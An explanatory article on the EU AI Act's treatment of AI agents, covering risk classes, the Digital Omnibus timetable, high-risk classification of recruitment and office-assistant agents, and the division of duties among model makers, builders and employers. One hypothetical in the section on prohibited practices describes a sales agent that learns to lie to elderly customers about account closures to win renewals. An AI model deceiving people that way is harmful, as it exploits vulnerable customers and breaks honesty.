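# AI agents under the EU AI Act: risk classes, transparency, traceability and accountability

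## What the EU AI Act regulates and what an AI agent is

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages that run to August 2028. It places duties on the companies and public bodies that make AI systems or use them professionally, and how strict those duties are depends mostly on what a system is for.

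An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out a series of actions, usually by operating other software, with little human involvement between steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) catalogues agents that answer customers, process invoices, write code and screen job applicants. The Act has no separate class for agents. Its requirements for any given agent follow from rules that legislators wrote for AI in general, starting from a 2021 Commission proposal.

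### Regulation in proportion to risk

Risk-based regulation matches regulatory effort to expected harm. The Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 million then counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing €10,000, since the expected loss is €1,000 in both cases. The Act does not require this calculation, which would be hard to do for an unfair rejection or an invasion of privacy. Instead, the legislators judged whole categories of use in advance and set stricter rules for the riskier ones. Recital 26, in the Act's preamble, says the rules should fit "the intensity and scope of the risks" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 26 Risk-based approach*).

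Most makers of AI therefore face no checks, by design. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, most AI systems pose limited or no risk, and inspecting them would cost money and protect nobody. But systems must be classified before they cause any harm, using whatever information is available at that point. Putting a harmless system in a strict class costs its maker money, and the maker will complain. If a harmful system is put in a lenient class, however, it reaches the market unchecked, and the authorities may first hear of it from the people it has hurt.

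Legal scholars disagree about how closely the Act follows its own risk-based principle. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) argues that risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI but that the Act departs from it in places.

### A product-safety law for software

The EU AI Act regulates AI under the model the EU already used for toys, lifts and medical devices, rather than licensing developers as states license banks. Under this model, the law sets requirements, and the maker tests the product against them, documents the result, affixes the CE marking (the maker's sign that the product conforms) and starts selling. National market surveillance authorities check products afterwards and can have them withdrawn or recalled. The Act adopts nearly all of this model's vocabulary. Its central procedure is the conformity assessment, which checks that a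 high-risk system meets the requirements before it reaches the market.

For some products, an outside organisation called a "notified body" must take part in the assessment. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, this currently applies only to biometric systems, as recital 43 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Providers of other listed systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, assess their own products, and an authority may never review the assessment unless something goes wrong.

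Product-safety law works best on things with a settled design and an obvious use, such as a lift, which its maker can test for carrying people up and down. Software has no obvious use, so the Act relies on its "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. How strictly the law treats a product therefore depends in large part on how the provider describes it.

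### Four classes and a separate track for models

The Commission presents the Act as a pyramid with four levels. The top level covers prohibited practices, of which there are now nine, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The next level covers high-risk systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or because it protects the safety of such a product. It can also be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or access to public services. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and ensure adequate accuracy and cybersecurity.

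The third level carries transparency duties under Article 50, chiefly for systems that interact with people or generate content. All other systems fall into the lowest level, which is largely unregulated. The prohibitions still apply to every system, and Article 4 obliges all makers and professional users to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

The pyramid is slightly misleading because more than one level can apply to the same system. A high-risk system that also chats with applicants, for example, is subject to the transparency duties as well as the high-risk ones.

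The risk pyramid does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Parliament and Council added a chapter on these models during the negotiations. It regulates them by capability because they have no single purpose by which to classify them. The most capable models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm, and their makers have further duties. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent running on another company's model therefore involves two regulated objects, the model and the system around it.

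Most of the duties fall on two roles, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity", so an employer who has an agent arrange business trips is a deployer, but someone who has it plan a family holiday is not. A firm can hold both roles at once, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. For example, a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both provider and deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the case of outsourced development, where the definition doesn't specify how much control a client must have before "has it developed" applies.

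### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The original Act would have applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 and the last of its rules a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this schedule. The current dates are as follows.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
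| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models; rules on governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; enforcement against makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
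| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products under Annex I |

As of December 2026, the Act applies only in part. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August. The high-risk rules, which make up most of what the Act would require of a consequential agent, will not apply for at least another year.

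The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original high-risk deadline. The Official Journal, which is authoritative, records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The two presidents signed the text on 8 July, and the Journal published it on 24 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, instead dates the adoption to 29 May.

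The European Parliament and Council postponed the requirements by sixteen months for Annex III and twelve months for Annex I. In recital 40 they explain that the technical standards and guidance that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Under the old date, companies would have faced requirements they had no agreed way to meet, and some countries would have had no authority in place to enforce them.

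Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only bought itself time. Raposo objects that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it asks too little could also call the changes cosmetic, because the four risk classes and the method of sorting systems into them remain the same. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), its press release on the June vote, presents this continuity as a merit, stressing that the law keeps its main provisions and its risk-based approach.

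Some of the Omnibus's other amendments are substantive. It added the ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It moved machinery from the Act's direct scope to the EU's machinery law. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, sole authority over many systems that companies build on their own models.

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to recital 39, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, provided that at least one was lawfully on the market by then. A provider who sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design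 is unchanged. Agents may not stay exempt for long, because a builder who keeps replacing the underlying model or adding tools will find it hard to argue that the design has stayed the same.

### The parts of an agent

Most agents share one basic construction. At the centre is a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The builder supplies instructions, a standing text that sets out the agent's task and limits. Tools are the pieces of outside software that the agent can operate, such as a mailbox, a database or a web browser. Memory is the record of what has happened so far in the task, sometimes with notes from earlier tasks. An ordinary computer program holds these parts together and runs them in a loop:

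1. The program gives the model the instructions, the user's goal, a list of the available tools and the contents of memory.
2. The model produces a plan, or the next step of one, usually in the form of a tool call: a request to open a file, for instance, or to send an email with a given text.
3. The program carries out the tool call.
4. The program adds the result to memory, whether that is the contents of the file or an error message, and runs the model again.

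The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

Nannini and colleagues treat the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an AI agent and a standalone language model. With access to a mailbox, for example, a model can send a rejection letter as well as write it, and so affect the person who receives it. In their account, an agent also breaks a goal into sub-tasks, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things in the outside world, and adjusts its plan in light of results.

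How much an agent does alone is often a setting. Builders can require a person to confirm every tool call, only payments, or nothing. Whatever the setting, nobody writes down the sequence of actions beforehand. The builder knows which tools are available and can test how the agent tends to use them, but the agent chooses its steps for a particular task as it runs, and a slightly different file or error message can change them.

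### How the Commission places agents under the Act

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for the Act, the European Commission says that agents are not a separate category and do not need to be, because the existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and, together with its interface, forms an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission says "typically" deliberately, because people use the word "agent" for quite different things and the law does not define it.

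The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains that the Act applies only to systems that meet the definition in Article 3(1). The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists the seven elements that the guidelines identify in that definition. The system must be machine-based, operate with some degree of autonomy, pursue explicit or implicit objectives, infer from its input how to produce outputs, and be able to influence physical or virtual surroundings through those outputs. It may also adapt after release, but does not have to. The Commission's reading seems right, and an agent that reads a mailbox and answers the messages clearly fits the definition. If anything, the phrase about influencing surroundings fits such an agent better than it fits a chatbot.

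The definition brings an agent under the Act but does not settle which risk class it belongs to. The Commission's answer on this is mostly conditional. Transparency rules apply if the agent is meant to interact with people or generate content, and the high-risk rules apply if it qualifies as high-risk. The answer is more specific on two points. Builders may need safeguards against harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, both of which the Act prohibits, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as carrying systemic risk.

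The Commission also describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". Nannini and colleagues quoted that phrase in April 2026, when they found no AI Office guidance specifically on agents. The phrase is still on the Commission's page, which has since been updated with the Omnibus's new dates. For now, the AI Office is monitoring developments and has issued a tender for technical help that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents.

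The Omnibus added the term "Agentic AI" to the law in a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for the technologies a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". It creates no duties for makers of agents. It also fits agents poorly, because another code already covers generative systems that run on general-purpose models, and most agents now on sale are such systems. The code will rarely apply to an agent that works in an office, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that go to notified bodies.

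### Two agents

Two invented products show how differently the same technology can meet these rules.

The first is a recruitment agent. A software company builds it on a language model rented from a model maker and sells it to employers solely for recruitment. The employer connects it to a mailbox and supplies a job description. The agent opens each application, extracts the candidate's experience and qualifications, compares them with the description, ranks the candidates, and emails invitations to some and rejections to the rest. The software company is the system's provider, the employer is its deployer, and the model maker is the provider of the model. The Commission gives software that sorts CVs as an example of high-risk AI, and Nannini and colleagues class this kind of agent as high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III.

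The second is an office assistant agent, which its provider sells for any task and advertises for drafting, scheduling and research. It has access to the user's email, calendar and files and to a web browser. A manager puts forty job applications in a folder and tells the assistant to pick the best five and write politely to the others. It opens the files, compares the candidates, makes a list and sends the emails. Its tool calls may be identical to those of the recruitment agent, and a candidate it ranks unfairly loses the same job, but its provider never described it as a tool for hiring.

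## How an agent is sorted into a risk class

A provider must determine its agent's risk class before the agent goes on sale. It must check, in this order, whether Article 5 of the Act bans the practice, whether the agent is a regulated product or protects the safety of one, and whether Annex III lists the intended use. A listed use normally makes the agent high-risk. Article 6(3) contains four exemptions, but none applies to an agent that profiles people.

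The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed official reading of the high-risk part of this test. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, more than three months after the deadline in Article 6(5). The guidelines will not be binding even in final form, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Businesses had until 23 July to propose changes, according to a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026 and expects market surveillance authorities to use it as their starting point. The Commission does not appear to have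 adopted it by early December, so any paragraph of the draft could still change.

### Prohibited practices

On its help page about agents, the European Commission singles out two of the Act's nine bans as "particularly relevant". Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

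Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or its effect. Suppose a company tells a sales agent to maximise renewals and lets it vary its messages. The agent finds that elderly customers renew more often when it falsely warns them that their account closes tomorrow. Nobody at the company wrote the lie or wanted it. The company could argue about the word "purposefully" in point (a), but point (b) does not contain that word, and its ban may well apply if the customers lose enough money. A provider therefore has to test what the agent does to clear this step, because a careful product description is not enough.

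Neither the recruitment agent nor the office assistant breaches Article 5 as described. The recruitment agent would come close if its provider added video interviews and the agent inferred applicants' emotions from their faces. Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission highlights this ban in its draft chapter on employment. The ban concerns biometric data. In the Commission's view, the way a person types can be biometric data but the content of the text is not, so an agent that looks for enthusiasm in a cover letter would probably fall outside the ban. If a system meets the conditions of both a ban and a high-risk use, the ban prevails and no safeguard makes the system lawful.

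### Regulated products

The product route in Article 6(1) has two conditions. One of the EU laws listed in Annex I must cover the product, and that law must require an outside body to assess it. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data. If its intended purpose meets the legal definition of a medical device, its provider must satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act.

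The exemptions in Article 6(3) do not apply to this route. Osborne Clarke also reads the assessment condition in the draft guidelines as broad, which would cover more AI inside regulated products than businesses may have assumed. Most office software does not meet the first condition, and neither do the two example agents.

### The uses in Annex III

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Within each area the annex lists particular high-risk uses, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, so working in one of these areas does not by itself make a system high-risk. For example, an agent that judges whether a private person can repay a loan is high-risk under point 5(b), but one that judges whether a company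 can repay is not, even when it also looks at the owner who backs the company's loan.

The provider compares the list with the intended purpose the system has when it goes on sale. The system doesn't need to have been used yet, and its performance doesn't matter at this stage.

Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The Commission interprets all of these terms broadly. A system is covered if it "appreciably influences" the decision about who gets the job, for instance by drawing up a shortlist, even if it does not make the decision itself. One of the draft's examples, a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces rankings such as "top 5 candidates", is very close to the recruitment agent. The Commission classes this tool as high-risk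 because recruiters use its rankings as a primary input, even though they remain free to override it.

### Exemptions and profiling

The four exemptions in Article 6(3) cover systems that fall under a listed use but do not materially influence the decision. The European Commission gives examples of each.

- **Narrow procedural tasks.** A system may sort school applications by the grade applied for. It may not score them or label documents as more or less useful.
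- **Improving completed human work.** A system may flag errors in a finished assessment. If it proposes a substantially different answer, it is no longer improving the work.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** A system may point out that a teacher's marks have become inconsistent, provided that a person properly reviews the finding before changing anything.
- **Preparatory tasks.** A system may find the legal provisions that an official needs for a benefits case. It may not recommend how to decide the case.

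The Commission says that providers must interpret these conditions narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke warns that the exceptions could be narrower than many providers expect. Even without a narrow reading, agents fit the conditions poorly, because two of the four apply only where a person has already done the work, and the other two exclude judgement about the case, which is often what a customer buys an agent for.

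Parts of an agent's work can still qualify. The draft contains enough recruitment examples to take a hiring agent apart step by step.

| What the agent does | The draft's treatment of a system that does only this |
|---|---|
| Organises the information in CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Checks a candidate's professional accreditation against an official register | Exempt |
| Compares candidates with the job description and ranks them | High-risk |
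| Acknowledges receipt of applications by email | Exempt |
| Proposes interview times and sends reminders | Exempt |

The recruitment agent reads CVs, sends emails and ranks candidates, and the ranking determines the risk class of the whole product. The agent's rejections and invitations are more than logistics, because they carry out the ranking.

Profiling would rule out an exemption anyway. The Act uses the definition in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Simply grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count as profiling, but predicting from someone's career whether they suit a job does. The recruitment agent's provider therefore could not claim an exemption by arguing that the ranking only prepares the employer's decision.

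The rule also protects people other than the applicants. The European Commission describes a tool that compares recruiters' choices with past hiring patterns to detect inconsistencies. The tool could qualify for the third exemption, but not if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A similar audit tool that uses only anonymised records of past decisions remains exempt.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. Before release, a provider that claims one must record the system's purpose, the listed use it falls under, the exemption, and why the system does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the record, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk rules.

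### Human approval and linked agents

In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission says that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system falls under Annex III, because it does not change what the system is for. Under paragraph 71, human involvement has a limited role in the exemptions. A provider can cite the human's part in the process as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, is preparatory or only improves finished work. The provider cannot lower the system's risk class just by adding an approval button.

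An employer who confirms every email from the recruitment agent is therefore still using a high-risk system. This seems right, because someone who approves a shortlist of five may never open the other thirty-five applications, and would then have no way of noticing that the ranking was unfair. The Commission makes a similar point about background checks on applicants, where a person formally reviews each file but the system's risk scores heavily influence who advances. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if a provider could take a system out of the high-risk class by including that oversight.

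Another way to lower the risk class is to divide the product, which paragraph 75 addresses. Suppose the software company replaces its recruitment agent with four smaller agents that read applications, score them, manage the calendar and write the emails. Three of the four might qualify for an exemption on their own. The Commission would assess them as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It expressly extends this to agents that interact "through linked actions", provided those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. In that case, the exemptions for the individual parts no longer apply.

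Under paragraph 76, a procedural function keeps its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure the outputs that influence the decision. A calendar agent that another company sells to all kinds of businesses should therefore stay outside the high-risk class, even if a recruitment agent sends it requests. The case is harder when an employer connects agents from several companies, none of which planned the combination. The draft's paragraphs on linked systems do not settle who would be the provider of the combined system, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 divides responsibility among the companies involved.

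The rule on linked actions does not bring all general-purpose AI models into the high-risk category. Paragraph 75 concerns AI systems that someone has configured for a listed use, and the Act regulates models separately. A language model does not become a hiring system just because one of its thousands of business customers builds one with it. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for agents, therefore reads the rule too broadly when it argues that the rule could make all these models high-risk.

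### One design, several classes

Most agents are built in the same basic way, but their legal positions differ widely. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. They illustrate this with nine common categories of agent. They also list duties under other laws, but the table below gives only their findings on the AI Act.

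| Category | Typical actions | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, processes refunds | Transparency duties; high-risk if part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates | High-risk |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency duties |
| Finance and accounting | Processes invoices, reconciles accounts | High-risk if it assesses creditworthiness |
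| Sales and marketing | Drafts messages, manages advertising | Transparency duties |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Transparency duties; more risk if it feeds high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | Diagnoses faults, restarts services | High-risk if it runs critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | High-risk as a medical device |
| Personal assistant | Manages email, meetings and travel | Transparency duties |

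Only two of the nine categories are high-risk throughout, and one of them, healthcare, is too broad, since an agent that only schedules appointments is unlikely to count as a medical device. Some of the lower-risk entries also need qualifying in light of the draft guidelines published a month later. The European Commission does not consider a marketing agent high-risk if it promotes a company as a pleasant place to work, but does if it selects which social media users see a particular vacancy.

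The risk class can even depend on who uses the software. The Commission classes a tool that matches candidates with vacancies as high-risk when an employer or employment agency uses it. A tool that does the same matching for a jobseeker, and shows the results to nobody else, falls outside Annex III because the jobseeker controls it and it is not part of the employer's selection process.

The personal assistant's risk class is the most doubtful. Nannini and colleagues list distributing action items, presumably after a meeting, as one of its actions. If the assistant gives each task to whoever has time, this probably doesn't affect its risk class. If it gives the demanding tasks to the people who have been quickest in the past, it may fall under point 4(b) of Annex III, which covers allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits. The user might not notice which way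 the assistant assigns tasks.

### The class of the office assistant

The provider of the office assistant sells it for any task and never mentions hiring. On a literal reading, that should keep the assistant out of the high-risk class. Paragraph 77 of the draft supports this, because it rules out high-risk status under Annex III for a system whose intended purpose includes no listed use.

Paragraph 12 leads to the opposite result. It concerns providers that present a system as broadly applicable and "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses". The European Commission would deem the intended purpose of such a system to include the high-risk uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An assistant with access to email and files can easily pick five job applications out of forty, and its provider could reasonably foresee a manager asking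 it to. The assistant would therefore be high-risk from the day it went on sale, even if no manager ever used it for hiring. The exemptions would not apply, because ranking applicants involves profiling them.

Besides hiring, a provider that excludes nothing would have to account for marking exams, assessing borrowers and any other foreseeable listed use of the assistant. Few providers would accept that burden for a product that mostly drafts emails, so paragraph 12 will in practice push them to exclude the listed uses.

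Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's website shows a manager shortlisting applicants with the assistant. The Commission wants the limits set out clearly, concretely and coherently in all of the provider's materials. Before the draft appeared, Nannini and colleagues had described the same choice for general-purpose agent platforms, whose providers could either restrict the purpose or design for the most demanding foreseeable class. They recommend technical as well as contractual restrictions, though the draft does not expressly require technical ones. A technical restriction seems feasible here, if imperfect, because a model that can rank job applications can usually recognise them and refuse to rank them.

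Suppose the provider excludes hiring everywhere and the manager uses the assistant for it anyway. The assistant as sold stays outside the high-risk class, even though the rejected applicants have lost the same chance of a job. Under Article 25, the employer may have taken on the provider's duties by changing the system's purpose. *Boiling the Frog* discusses nearly the same case and concludes that the provider of the general-purpose agent bears the high-risk duties, because someone must. Under the draft, that conclusion holds only if the provider failed to exclude hiring.

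Paragraph 12 may not survive a challenge in court. Article 3(12) ties the intended purpose to what the provider's materials specify, and a provider that doesn't mention hiring hasn't specified it. The Commission also distinguishes intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in paragraph 10, then relies on foreseeability in paragraph 12 to decide what the intended use is. The Commission's best answer is that "any task" includes hiring, so the provider has specified it. That is a good answer for the office assistant but a weaker one for a product whose provider advertises only drafting and scheduling. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers it unsettled whether a provider's description is decisive or whether authorities may look at how people use an agent.

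### The dispute over sorting by purpose

The high-risk test does not consider how much an agent does unaided, what it can access or how many actions it chains together. Critics consider this a serious gap. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the reliance on a static intended purpose the Act's "foundational flaw". It argues that the developer cannot foresee an agent's intermediate steps, so a purpose written down beforehand cannot capture the risk. Long chains of actions also add risk of their own. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes fifty steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time.

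The objection has less force against the recruitment agent than against the office assistant, whose uses are as open-ended as its steps. The recruitment agent's steps vary from one application to the next, but it always serves the same purpose, which is enough to show that it can keep people from getting jobs. Unforeseeable steps make the agent hard to test before release, but that is a separate problem from classifying it.

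One alternative is to class agents by their level of autonomy. Nannini and colleagues describe a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that carry out many steps alone. They also cite an OECD typology from February 2026 that combines autonomy with adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. A law based on such a scale would impose stricter duties on agents that need less human approval. *Mind The Gap* rejects this approach as well, saying that agentic autonomy is not "a slider". That claim is hard to reconcile with products that let users switch approval on and off.

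Autonomy alone is a poor basis for classifying the office assistant. The assistant would be in a low class if the manager had to confirm each email and in a high one otherwise, even though the unfair ranking is the same in both cases. The provider also could not know the class before release, because the manager chooses the setting afterwards. An ordinary scoring program that ranks applicants but takes no actions would fall into the lowest class, although it can harm them just as much.

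The other alternative starts from what an agent can do. Nannini and colleagues want providers to draw up a full inventory of the actions an agent can take in the outside world, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They offer this as a way to comply with the Act, not as a replacement for its risk classes. They also suggest arranging actions in a hierarchy of domain, business process, decision type and individual action, so that each action inherits the legal duties and risks of the levels above it. If the office assistant were about to send a rejection, the software around it could trace the email to a hiring decision and require closer oversight than for a lunch invitation.

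An inventory reveals dangers unrelated to the uses listed in Annex III. For example, the office assistant could send a confidential contract to the wrong client or delete a year of correspondence. Nannini and colleagues point to a draft cybersecurity standard that gives the example of an email agent that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. The standard is meant to support the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the Act does not oblige the provider of an assistant in a lower risk class to follow it.

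A list of an agent's tools cannot replace the purpose test. "Send email" is the same entry whether the message is a lunch invitation or a job rejection, and the hierarchy separates the two only because someone added hiring to it as a sensitive domain. A tool inventory is most useful alongside the purpose test, because it shows what could go wrong with an agent even when nobody uses the agent for a listed high-risk purpose.

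Defenders of the Act's approach say that rules stay useful longer when they don't name specific technologies. Nannini and colleagues see the lack of a legal category for agents as a deliberate choice that spares legislators from rewriting definitions whenever designs change. The results so far are mixed. The recruitment category in the Commission's 2021 proposal covers today's hiring agents without difficulty. However, general-purpose models already needed a separate chapter before the Act was adopted, and the office assistant, like the model it runs on, has no single purpose.

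Defenders can also point out that the Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without a new law. A new use must pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already on the list (*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, 2026). Under Article 7(2), the Commission must consider, among other things, how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. Autonomy can therefore affect which uses are added, but it is not part of the Annex III test for an individual product.

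This power would be of limited use for the office assistant, because Article 7(1) allows the Commission to add uses only within the eight existing areas. The Commission could add another employment use if assistants began to harm workers in some new way. But a general class for agents with wide access to people's email and files would require new legislation, because leaking a contract or deleting a mailbox belongs to none of the eight areas.

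South Korea also sorts AI mainly by use. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas. These areas include energy, healthcare, transport, and evaluations such as hiring and loan screening, so the recruitment agent might also count as high-impact there. A business must check in advance whether its system is high-impact and can ask the science ministry to confirm the classification. Like the EU, South Korea has separate rules for the most powerful models, which it identifies by the amount of computing used in training. Its list of areas is easier to extend than the EU's, since the government can add whole new areas by presidential decree.

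## How duties are divided between model maker, agent builder and user

An agent's risk class determines which duties apply, but an agent rarely involves only one company. The recruitment agent involves the model maker, the software company, the employer, and the suppliers of the mailbox, calendar and search services it uses. The main duties are divided as follows.

| Who owes the duty | To whom | What it consists of |
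|---|---|---|
| Model maker | AI Office, on request | Technical documentation of the model |
| Model maker | Software company | Information on what the model can and cannot do |
| Tool supplier | Software company | Information, access and help, as set out in a written agreement |
| Software company | Employer | A system that meets the high-risk requirements, with instructions for use |
| Employer | Software company | Reports of risks and serious incidents |
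| Employer | Applicant | Notice that it uses a high-risk system; an explanation of the decision on request |

The model maker's duties already apply, but the other duties depend on the high-risk rules, which start to apply to hiring on 2 December 2027. Until then, the software company's duties to the employer come mostly from their contract and from other laws, such as the GDPR.

### What every model maker owes

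Article 53 gives the maker of any general-purpose model four duties. It must keep technical documentation, covering among other things how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must tell companies that want to build on the model what the model can and cannot do, so that they can meet their own duties. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A maker that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

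The model maker has to tell the software company less than it has to tell the authorities. Annex XII lists what the company must be told, including the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the input and output formats and some information about the training data. The list does not include safety-test results, so a company that wants to know how often the model loses track of its instructions halfway through a long task will probably have to run the tests itself. If the maker withholds information it is required to provide, the company can complain to the AI Office.

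Even a willing model maker could not supply everything a builder needs. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that some risks arise only once a builder has put the model into a particular agent with particular tools. The software company knows that its agent will open attachments from strangers and send emails in the employer's name, while the model maker may not know that the agent exists. Other problems are easier for the model maker to solve. For instance, stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data works better if the maker does it once than if every builder tries separately.

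### Models with systemic risk

Training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) is one of two ways it can enter the stricter class. Article 51 presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore carries systemic risk. Its maker must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size and its number of users. Point (e), which the Commission cites in its answer on agents, adds the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission could therefore designate a model that was trained with relatively little compute but can work unaided for hours.

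Article 55 requires makers of these models to test them, including by simulated attack, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

*Regulating AI Agents* objects to the Act's reliance on training compute, because an agent's risk also depends on the tools and permissions that others add later. It contrasts the Act with recent laws in California and New York, which attach duties to large developers instead of to particular models. Those laws avoid some of the difficulty of classifying models but could miss a highly capable agent from a small company. Annex XIII partly answers the objection by letting the Commission consider tools. But the annex concerns the model, and nobody has to reconsider the model's status each time a builder connects it to something new.

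### Agents in the Code of Practice

Makers that sign the Code of Practice can use it to show that they meet Article 55. They commit to looking for systemic risks in general and to assessing four in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination by the recruitment agent is not one of the four, so responsibility for it lies mainly with the software company and the employer, however powerful the underlying model.

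The European Commission lists the passages of the Code that are relevant to agents. Model makers have to consider whether a model can operate autonomously and plan far ahead, which tools it can use, how closely people supervise it and how it interacts with other AI systems. When they test the model, they must give it tools and supporting software comparable to what it will have in use. The Code also suggests safeguards for groups of agents, such as model identifiers, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring tools, though only as examples.

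The commitment on testing probably matters most, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still carry it out piece by piece when a program runs it in a loop. But a maker with thousands of business customers cannot rebuild each customer's agent. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) point out that makers' duties to assess risks from "foreseeable" uses of their models in agents already apply but remain vague. They ask the AI Office to explain what these assessments must cover.

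Once the model maker has the test results, it must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for whatever the tests missed. If the risk is too high, the maker must restrict the release or hold it back.

Commitment 8 requires the maker to assign four responsibilities for managing these risks within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a large company, a board committee might oversee the process, and the executive in charge of the model would own the risk. A separate risk team would advise and monitor that executive, and auditors would tell the board whether the arrangement works. Dividing the roles means that an executive with a launch date to meet is not the only person judging whether the launch is safe. The maker must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

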